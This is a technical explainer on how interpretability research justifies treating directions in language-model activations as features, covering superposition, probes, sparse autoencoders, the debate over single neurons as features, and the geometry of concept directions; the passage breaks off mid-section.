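# How interpretability research justifies treating directions in neural networks as features

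## What it means to call a direction in a neural network a feature

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In language models, much of this work rests on the idea that the numbers inside the network make most sense as combinations of directions in a high-dimensional space, and that some of these directions stand for things a person could name, such as the French language, the past tense or a refusal to answer. Researchers often call such a direction a feature, usually meaning that the model represents the thing and uses it, not just that the direction correlates with it. A measurement on a direction seldom shows this without further premises, which papers often leave out.

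### Inside a transformer

A network's weights are numbers that stay the same for every input once training ends, while its activations are the values it computes for a particular input. Researchers can record all of these numbers, so Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the central difficulty is complexity.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vector passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, process the vector at each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021)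 calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because the layers pass information through it and it does no processing itself. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

An MLP consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron has two weight vectors. With its read vector r it takes the dot product r · x, which means multiplying r and the residual stream x entry by entry and adding up the products. It adds a constant and passes the sum through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The outcome is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its write vector w by that number and adds the product to the stream. Over all neurons, and leaving aside a constant vector,

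MLP(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(rᵢ · x + bᵢ) wᵢ

The formula doesn't require a neuron's two vectors to point the same way. If w points opposite to r, the neuron removes from the stream some of what it just read. Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors suspect that some neurons serve this purpose.

After the last layer comes the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the final state gives that token's score as the next word, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A row is therefore, in the words of *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), the "output direction that token's logit reads from", a logit being such a score. It is one of the few directions whose job anyone can look up in the wiring. (The model also rescales the vector before each read. Neighbouring weights can absorb most of that step, so written formulas usually omit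 it.)

The network's wiring gives less help in identifying directions elsewhere in the residual stream. A direction is a unit vector u, and projecting the activation x onto it gives one number per input, u · x. If we rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before, so the stream's coordinate axes have no special standing. The axes inside the MLP do, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such axes a privileged basis, and add that it makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

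### Three senses of "feature"

The word has at least three meanings in this literature, and an argument can slide from one to the next without anyone noticing.

A feature may be a property of the input, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. These properties exist whether or not any network represents them. A feature may also be a pattern in the activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use this purely geometric sense in *Position*. They define a feature as any subspace (a line, a plane or something larger through the origin) and leave its meaning to be established by further evidence. Finally, a feature may be a variable that earlier layers compute and later layers use, so that changing it changes the output in the corresponding way.

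Whether a sentence has an even number of letters is a property of the input. A direction in some layer might happen to track this property, in which case the activations would contain a matching pattern. But it would be odd to say that the model uses the property unless a later layer responded to that pattern.

Definitions combine these senses in different ways. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a geometric structure that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors considered three definitions. They thought "any function of the input" was too broad, because it counts a mixture like "cat plus car" as a feature just as it does "cat". Limiting features to properties humans understand seemed too narrow, since a protein-folding model may track a chemical structure that nobody has yet described.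 They settled loosely on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. This definition is also hard to apply to an existing network, because it depends on what a hypothetical one would do.

Predicting or controlling a model requires the third sense of "feature", a variable the model uses, and the word should have that meaning by default.

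### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

The usual bridge from properties to directions is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions:

x = Σⱼ aⱼ fⱼ

Here fⱼ is the direction of feature j, which is the same for every input, and aⱼ is its strength on the current input, which is zero if the feature is absent. Some authors add a constant vector. The strengths may depend on the text in very complicated ways, but only the last step, from strengths to activation, has to be linear.

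There is a decent argument for expecting networks to represent concepts as directions. A neuron starts by computing a dot product, so it can detect anything that lies along a direction in one step, whereas decoding a more tangled representation would take extra layers. Barez and his co-authors distinguish a strong version of this hypothesis, that directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, that they suit only some concepts. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

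The formula also combines two separate claims, that features add and scale and that each feature is one-dimensional. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models*, acknowledged this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). A compass bearing, for example, might occupy a circle in a plane and still add to other features in the ordinary way. Olah considers adding and scaling much more fundamental. He wrote that if this property failed, it would be "back to the drawing board", but that most existing methods could adapt to features of several dimensions with little change.

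A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but if small overlaps are tolerable, the number grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions.

Superposition causes interference between features. Suppose two feature directions have a dot product of 0.1, and the second feature is active at strength 5. Projecting onto the first direction then gives 0.5, even though the first feature is absent. A neuron can filter that out with a threshold. But if twenty such features were active together and each added 0.5, the false reading would be 10, which no reasonable threshold could filter out. So superposition is worthwhile only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

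Superposition would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons don't prove that there is superposition. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out that perpendicular features also make neurons polysemantic if the features don't line up with individual neurons. For example, the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) are perpendicular, yet the first neuron responds to both. Researchers have long disputed whether neurons are nevertheless the better unit.

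### Reading a feature and writing it

So far "the direction of a feature" has sounded like one thing. With overlapping features it is two, as two dimensions are enough to show. Let

f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

The feature directions f₁ and f₂ both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. If an input activates the first feature at strength 2 and the second at strength 5, the activation is 2f₁ + 5f₂ = (5, 4).

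Projecting (5, 4) onto f₁ to recover the 2 gives 5 instead, because f₂ contributes the other 3. The vector (0.8, −0.6) removes that contribution. Its dot product with f₂ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 and its dot product with f₁ is 0.8, so its dot product with (5, 4) is 1.6, which is 2 times 0.8. Rescaling the vector to (1, −0.75) gives exactly 2. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) gives the general condition that a vector for recovering the signal without interference is perpendicular to the distracting direction and has a dot product of 1 with the signal direction.

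The reading direction, (0.8, −0.6), lies about 37 degrees away from f₁. If someone adds it to the activation to increase the first feature, they add 1.25 units of f₁ but also remove 0.75 units of f₂.

A vector that ignores f₂ cannot also ignore a third feature along (0, 1), because in two dimensions every vector that ignores f₂ is a multiple of (0.8, −0.6), which gives −0.6 on the third feature. When there are more features than dimensions, generally no linear reader is right on every input, so both the model and the researcher have to rely on the interfering features being rare. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) accordingly distinguishes superposed features that a linear decoder can recover to within a small error from those that need a nonlinear decoder.

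This matters for the most common tool in the field, the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. A linear probe's weights form a reading vector. If f₂ is present at random in the training examples, the weights will tend towards (0.8, −0.6), because that reading vector cancels f₂'s interference. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) notes that its own probes can likewise give weight to some dimensions only to cancel noise they share with informative ones. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the reading vector a filter and the writing direction a pattern. They estimate the pattern with a regression that predicts the activations from the label, rather than the label from the activations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls probes that predict the label decoding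 probes and those that predict the activations encoding probes.

For a yes-or-no property, the pattern reduces to the mean activation of examples with the property minus the mean of those without it. In the toy case, this difference gives f₁ if f₂ is equally strong on average in both groups. If f₂ is one unit stronger wherever f₁ is present, the difference is (1.6, 0.8), which is about 27 degrees away from f₁. Neither method is reliable without some knowledge of what else varies in the data.

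### Interventions and sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, which only observes activations, activation patching changes them. Researchers run the model on one input, replace part of its activation with the value from another input, and check whether the output shifts toward the output for the other input. They can replace a whole layer or only the component along one direction u. In the second case, the patched activation is x + (u · x′ − u · x)u, where x′ comes from the other input. Patching along a single direction can produce misleading results of its own. Steering is a cruder intervention in which researchers add a chosen vector, multiplied by some factor, to the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

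Joshi and her co-authors classify such evidence by the claims it supports. A successful probe for refusal shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer. If an intervention on the layer changes refusal, that shows the layer can affect refusal under the test conditions, but the model may normally refuse through a different mechanism.

All of these methods need a property or a direction to start from. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without one. It is a second, small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. For an activation x it computes

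z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

where each zᵢ is the activation of one latent and dᵢ is the direction that latent writes. Training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, which keeps most latents at zero, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The dᵢ normally have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ, without becoming sparser. Some variants drop the second term and keep only the k largest latents. Each latent reads with a row of W and writes along its direction dᵢ, so the two-dimensional example applies here too.

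An SAE outputs only numbers and vectors, so researchers usually name a latent by having a language model read the texts on which it is most active and write a description. The auto-interpretability score measures how well that description predicts where the latent is active on other text.

### From a direction to a feature

None of these procedures is enough by itself to establish that a direction is a feature in the third sense. That claim also requires assumptions linking it to the measurement, and the same five recur.

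1. The unit is right. Studying neurons, directions, latents or weight matrices presupposes that the model's variables come in pieces of that kind. If a variable is spread over forty latents, a correct account of one of them may say little about it.
2. The geometry is right. A single direction presupposes a straight line with strength as the distance along it. Comparing two directions by their angle also presupposes a ruler. In *Toy Models*, Elhage and colleagues observe that one can apply an arbitrary invertible linear map to word embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow. The model is identical afterwards. The angles, in general, are not.
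3. The label is right. A direction that separates French from English text might track accented letters.
4. The model uses the direction. Information can sit in an activation without any later layer reading it, and a vector that changes the output when someone adds it may be one the model never produces.
5. The decomposition is unique. Calling the directions in a dictionary "the model's features" presupposes that no other dictionary would have served as well.

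Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, a steering experiment may show that adding a vector changes the model's output without showing that the vector's label is correct. A high auto-interpretability score supports the label but doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

The uniqueness assumption is called identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions permit only one answer, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the features. The formula x = Σⱼ aⱼ fⱼ alone does not make the features identifiable. For example, the activation (5, 4) can be written exactly as 2f₁ + 5f₂ or as 5(1, 0) + 4(0, 1).

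Sparsity can favor the true features over the coordinate axes. If only one of the two features is ever active at a time, every activation lies along f₁ or along f₂, and a dictionary made of those two explains each input with a single latent. The coordinate axes need two latents for every input that contains f₂. But if the features always occur together at equal strength, every activation lies along (1.6, 0.8), and the sparsest dictionary contains only that direction, which is neither feature. This dictionary also does better on the SAE objective, with a penalty of about 1.79 per unit of strength, compared with 2 for the true pair. Whether sparsity finds the true features therefore depends on the data, and a body of theorems addresses which properties of the data matter.

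The other safeguard is a null model, a comparison in which the thing being tested is absent by construction. In 4,000 dimensions, a linear classifier can split 1,000 points in general position into any two groups, even randomly assigned ones. Testing on fresh examples exposes this kind of spurious fit, but it doesn't show whether the network learned the property. A network with random weights still passes on a lot of information about its input, so a probe may read a property from it even though the network has learned nothing. For steering, the natural comparison is a random vector of the same length. Joshi and her co-authors warn that without a precise target, even a well-designed metric may validate structure no different from such baselines.

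## Single neurons as features

The simplest candidates for features are the neurons in a model's MLP layers. Researchers don't have to train anything to find them, and every model has a fixed, known set of them.

Neurons also have a mathematical advantage over arbitrary directions. Unlike the axes of the residual stream, the neuron axes can't be rotated without changing what the network computes. Suppose two neurons receive the values (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the axes along which ReLU acts. A neuron's output is also simple, because it is always a multiple of one write vector.

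A neuron is a real unit of the network's computation, but it is a feature only if its activation also stands for one thing. From 2020 onward, researchers reported many neurons that did not seem to meet this condition. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that few interpretability tools are now based on neurons. But they and several other researchers argued in 2026 that the field had given up on neurons too early.

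### The cat-and-car neuron

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presents both the early case for treating single neurons as features and the early case against it. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found neurons that detect curves at particular angles. They had seven kinds of evidence. For instance, images they optimised to excite such a neuron contained curves, and as they rotated a picture, the neuron gradually stopped firing while the one for the next angle started. They could also read a curve-detecting procedure off the weights, and artificial neurons whose weights they set by hand to follow it behaved much like the originals. Neurons for circles and spirals in later layers used the curve detectors as one would expect. This evidence supports the label "curve detector" and also shows that the network uses these neurons.

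Other neurons responded to unrelated things. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and his co-authors ruled out that it was responding to some subtle visual property shared by cats and cars, because the optimised images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. They called such neurons polysemantic and regarded them as a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight has to serve 25 possible connections between meanings.

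Olah and his co-authors found a neuron in one layer of a network that detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. This neuron fed several neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, and that layer had no equally pure car detector. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, and they named this superposition.

### One BERT neuron and three meanings

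The usual way to label a neuron is to look at the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that this can mislead, because the same neuron can seem to represent different things in different datasets. BERT is an early language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out or handling objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

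To find out how common this was, the team computed activations for 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any shared pattern. Each set contained the top-ranked sentences for a neuron, the top-ranked sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. A typical neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

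If a randomly chosen direction produces equally coherent examples, coherent examples are no evidence that a neuron is special. Bolukbasi et al. trace the effect partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the extreme end of almost any direction contains a cluster of related sentences. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the cluster at the end changes with the dataset. They did find words that became steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's axis. This held for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs within any one dataset, but for only 7.4% in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

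The result applies less directly to MLP neurons than its later use suggests. Bolukbasi and his co-authors use "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of BERT's final vector for a marker token that represents the whole sentence. Like the axes of any residual stream, these coordinates should in theory be no better than random directions. *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that such coordinates do stand out in practice, and tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimiser, which rescales the training updates for each coordinate separately.

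Other networks provided similar evidence, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that neurons were no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. It also cites Geva and colleagues, who later counted 3.6 patterns per neuron.

### The low scores of 2023

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a description of every MLP neuron in a version of GPT-2. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and had it guess the neuron's activation on each token of new text. By their most generous measure, only 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons (about 1.7%) were interpretable, meaning that their descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activation.

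A low score on this test can mean that the neuron has no simple meaning or that GPT-4 described it badly. OpenAI reported that scores rose when more capable models wrote the descriptions and when GPT-4 revised its descriptions after looking for counterexamples. Humans still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. When a human rater scored neurons on a 14-point rubric, the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

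The team had also tried to train models whose neurons each respond to one feature, by forcing most neurons to be inactive. In the extreme version, only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and his co-authors explain why with a small example. Suppose that four features A, B, C and D are equally common, never occur together, and each determine the next token. The network has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't.

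If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, so removing superposition doesn't guarantee that each neuron will have only one meaning.

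Bricken and his co-authors concluded that neurons were the wrong unit and turned to sparse autoencoders, as did much of the field.

### Cammarata's rereading

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. He had helped produce much of the original evidence. He found the car-and-dog circuit with Olah in 2019 and started the OpenAI project that produced the 1.7%. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

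Cammarata's main objection to the car-and-dog example is that if the network really stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons, something later in the network should use that combination to recover "car". He reports that nothing does, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. If nothing uses the combination, it is only a pattern in the activations, and the inference to superposition fails.

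He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He repeated this with networks whose sizes spanned a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. Superposition would instead predict that neurons in smaller networks combine unrelated things.

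Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mess to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new uses that build on its existing ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last of these look unrelated to someone who sees only the finished neuron.

This is a better argument against superposition than against polysemantic neurons. A neuron whose response spread gradually from one thing to another still responds to both, so a researcher who sees it fire has to work out which one is present. The history may make the combination less arbitrary, which would help researchers predict what else the neuron responds to.

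Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He calls the audits behind these figures preliminary.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Under ReLU an activation is never negative, but most current models use a different kind of neuron, called SwiGLU, with two read vectors, g and r. Its activation is

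a = SiLU(g · x) (r · x)

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The first factor acts as a gate. When it is open, the sign of a depends on r · x, and the neuron adds either a positive or a negative multiple of its write vector w. Since w and −w can have quite different effects, it is reasonable to count them separately. But it does mean that a neuron with one job for each sign counts as two clean poles.

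The 90% figure also depends on the cutoff below which activations are ignored. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump whose weaker activations include MAGA hats and people associated with Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Suppose the second neuron typically reaches 9 on the Titanic and 4 on steam engines. A cutoff of 6 would count only the Titanic, while a cutoff of 2 would also count steam engines, a related topic. The figure also depends on what an auditor counts as one thing. Cammarata mentions equivalent idioms in two languages, which one auditor might group together and another might separate. In small samples that he has examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against reading much into any single score.

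The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so the rise from one to the other doesn't show how much neurons or tools have improved. The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose whole range of activation GPT-4 could predict fairly well from a description. The 90% is the share of poles in a different model whose stronger activations seem to belong together, a test that a neuron could easily pass while failing the first.

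Other work from 2026 suggests that activations below the cutoff can matter. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports that even the neurons most associated with a concept are consistently polysemantic, but that different concepts tend to produce different ranges of activation with little overlap. Ignoring weak activations in such a neuron would leave a second concept uncounted even though it is still in the model. *NeuronScope* (2026) likewise argues that many neurons have several distinct activation patterns and that a single description obscures the differences between them.

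### How many neurons a model needs

In a companion paper that Goodfire published in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) asked whether weak activations affect the model at all. If they don't, leaving them out of the description is easier to defend.

Tigges and his co-authors studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that neurons exert most of their influence at the extremes, above the 97th percentile of their activation or below the 3rd.

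This is good evidence that most weak activations contribute little on average, but an average over ordinary text can hide a large loss on an unusual kind of text. The result also came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether it holds elsewhere, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

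In all four families of ordinary ("dense") models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
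|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Nobody can read 286,000 neurons to understand one token. This is compatible with Cammarata's main claim, since each neuron could still have a single function, but it weakens the inference from single-function neurons to an understandable network. Explaining a narrow behaviour, such as one grammatical choice, is a much smaller task than preserving a model's predictions on all text, and it can take far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. They also found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as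 SAEs.

The 92.2% also depends on which neurons are counted. The test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. The model Goodfire tested also has a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router, and the test left it untouched. According to inneratom-ai's calculation, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. If all the neurons are ranked together instead, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

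The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sent only punctuation to one expert, every neuron in that expert would have punctuation as its top examples, whatever the neuron computed. Neurons in experts do look unusually selective on the tokens that reach them, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from k-means, a standard algorithm for clustering similar vectors. The neurons looked almost as selective on these groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the effect may be smaller there.

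### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and his co-authors group a neuron's activations by the circuit involved, meaning the earlier components that drive the neuron and the later ones that use its output, and call each group a mode. They report that most neurons have either a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest, but they don't claim that every neuron means one thing. For example, one neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

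Grouping texts by circuit improves on grouping them by topic, because how similar two texts look to a person may not show whether they excite a neuron for the same reason. Researchers must still decide how different two circuits must be to count as separate modes. Bolukbasi's result is also a reason to compare against random directions. The paper includes such baselines in its analysis of modes, but its main results for descriptions use other comparisons.

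AI agents wrote the descriptions after experimenting on each neuron. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to reject. If the Colorado neuron's description wrongly said "American states", the judge would still accept every passage about Colorado. If 3% of random passages mention some state, it would also correctly reject the other 97%, for an accuracy of 98.5% on a balanced test. Testing the description on passages about Utah or Wyoming would expose the mistake.

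A second problem is that a description can do well on a balanced test and still be almost useless for finding a rarely active neuron's activations in ordinary text. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of the rest, the judge will produce about 50 false positives for every real case.

The simulation test is harder to pass. The researchers remove a neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a judge model has guessed token by token from the neuron's description. In the neuron's high range, this repairs 73% of the repairable damage. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible replacement could undo 8 of them, the simulated activations would undo nearly 6. A vague description would do poorly because the guesses have to match when the neuron fires and how strongly. The test also measures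 an effect on the model's output, so it is relevant to how the model uses the neuron as well as to whether the description is accurate.

In a third test, agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This text is like the optimised images in *Zoom In*. The test shows that the description matches something that activates the neuron, but not whether other things activate it too.

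The results of all three tests depend on the texts researchers choose, as the BERT study showed. testingthewaters (2026) makes this point about Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* and suggests trying gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training) and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. These are sensible choices because people want interpretability largely for cases where a model does something unexpected, and a description that works on ordinary web text may not work in those cases.

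### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, focus more on what a neuron contributes when it fires than on what made it fire. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the token "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't include the name.

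To read a neuron's output, they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced in July. A write vector in a middle layer is hard to interpret directly, because later layers will transform whatever it adds. The J-lens estimates their typical effect. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the calculation, one nudges the residual stream at some layer ℓ and records how the final layer moves in response. The average response over many positions and prompts is a matrix J_ℓ. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix U then gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

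scores = U J_ℓ w

The neuron tends to promote the highest-scoring tokens when its activation is positive, and the signs reverse when its activation is negative. For example, the "John" neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds −w.

With this method, Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. (They also report that write vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent related concepts.)

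The J-lens has its own linking assumptions. It replaces the later layers with their average response, which may be wrong for a particular prompt. Some positions also give very noisy responses that corrupt the average. Anthropic acknowledged this in October when it released an improved version that fits separate matrices to different clusters of activations and mostly discards the bad ones. The output is also limited to a list of tokens, but a neuron that tracks open brackets or cancels another neuron's output might have an important function that no list of words can describe.

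Whether the "John" neuron represents one concept depends on whether it is described by its inputs or its output. It responds to at least two kinds of text, but it has one effect on the output, which is to promote the word "John". Both descriptions are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. Using the neuron to detect discussion of the Bible would produce false positives on text about password crackers, but this wouldn't matter to someone using it to make the model write "John".

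In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare using neurons for detection and for steering. They pick neurons by their top examples, descriptions and J-lens readings, without training on labelled data. These neurons usually detect harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their write vectors steer the model about as well as trained methods do. Neurons being cleaner in what they write than in what they respond to would explain this difference, although a trained classifier also has the advantage of combining many neurons. The steering result is weaker evidence about the neuron itself, because the researcher may add the write vector at a strength well beyond what the neuron contributes on ordinary text.

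## Concept directions from word pairs and how to measure the angle between them

A neuron's write vector can be read directly from the model's weights, but a direction for gender or the past tense has to be found another way. The oldest method is to subtract word vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that in word embeddings, the vectors a network learns for individual words, "queen" minus "king" points in roughly the same direction as "woman" minus "man". If subtracting the male word from the female word gives the same direction in many such pairs, it seems natural to call it the gender direction.

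*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) made this argument precise for language models and showed that it leaves open how to measure the angle between two concept directions. This matters because researchers routinely use angles to decide whether two directions are the same or unrelated.

### Separate directions for words and contexts

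Let h be the model's final state, after the last rescaling, and let u_y be the row of the unembedding matrix for word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(u_y · h), so for any two words

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = (u_queen − u_king) · h

The difference between two rows is therefore a reading vector for the choice between those words. Park and colleagues use word pairs that ideally differ in only one concept, such as king/queen and man/woman. They define a concept as having a direction in word space if all its pairs differ by positive multiples of the same vector. An advantage of this vector over a probe is that it doesn't depend on a sample of texts. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe trained to detect French could rely partly on gender.

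A concept can also have a direction for contexts. For gender, one could subtract the final state after "He is the monarch of England" from the final state after "She is the monarch of England". The result counts as a gender direction only if adding it raises the odds of female words and doesn't change the odds for any concept that can vary independently of gender. Language can, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. The context direction for gender must therefore have a positive dot product with the word direction for gender and a dot product of zero with the word direction for language. If the two word directions aren't perpendicular, the context direction for gender differs from the word direction for gender, just as the reading and writing directions of overlapping features differ.

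### Why predictions leave the angle open

The scores for all words together are Uh, where U is the unembedding matrix. Take any invertible matrix A, and replace h with Ah and U with UA⁻¹. Then

(UA⁻¹)(Ah) = Uh

Every next-word probability is the same as before, and so is the training loss, which depends only on those probabilities. The angles are not the same. Let

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

This matrix leaves (1, 0) where it is and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), so the cosine between these two directions goes from 0 to 1/√2, or about 0.71. Each word's score does not change. For example, a word with row (2, 3) has a score of 2 + 12 = 14 for the state (1, 4). After the change, the row is (2, 1) and the state is (5, 4), so the score is 10 + 4 = 14.

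Other choices of A would make the angle between the two directions any value strictly between 0 and 180 degrees. So saying that the directions for gender and language are perpendicular does not by itself describe how the model behaves. Parallel directions, however, stay parallel under every A.

### The causal inner product

Nothing makes the ordinary dot product the right choice here, so Park and colleagues chose a different inner product. An inner product has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. They call an inner product causal if the word directions of causally separable concepts are perpendicular under it. Multiplying a concept's word direction by the M of a causal inner product also gives the concept's context direction, which is useful because pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to write.

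To find M, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads them to

M = Cov(u)⁻¹

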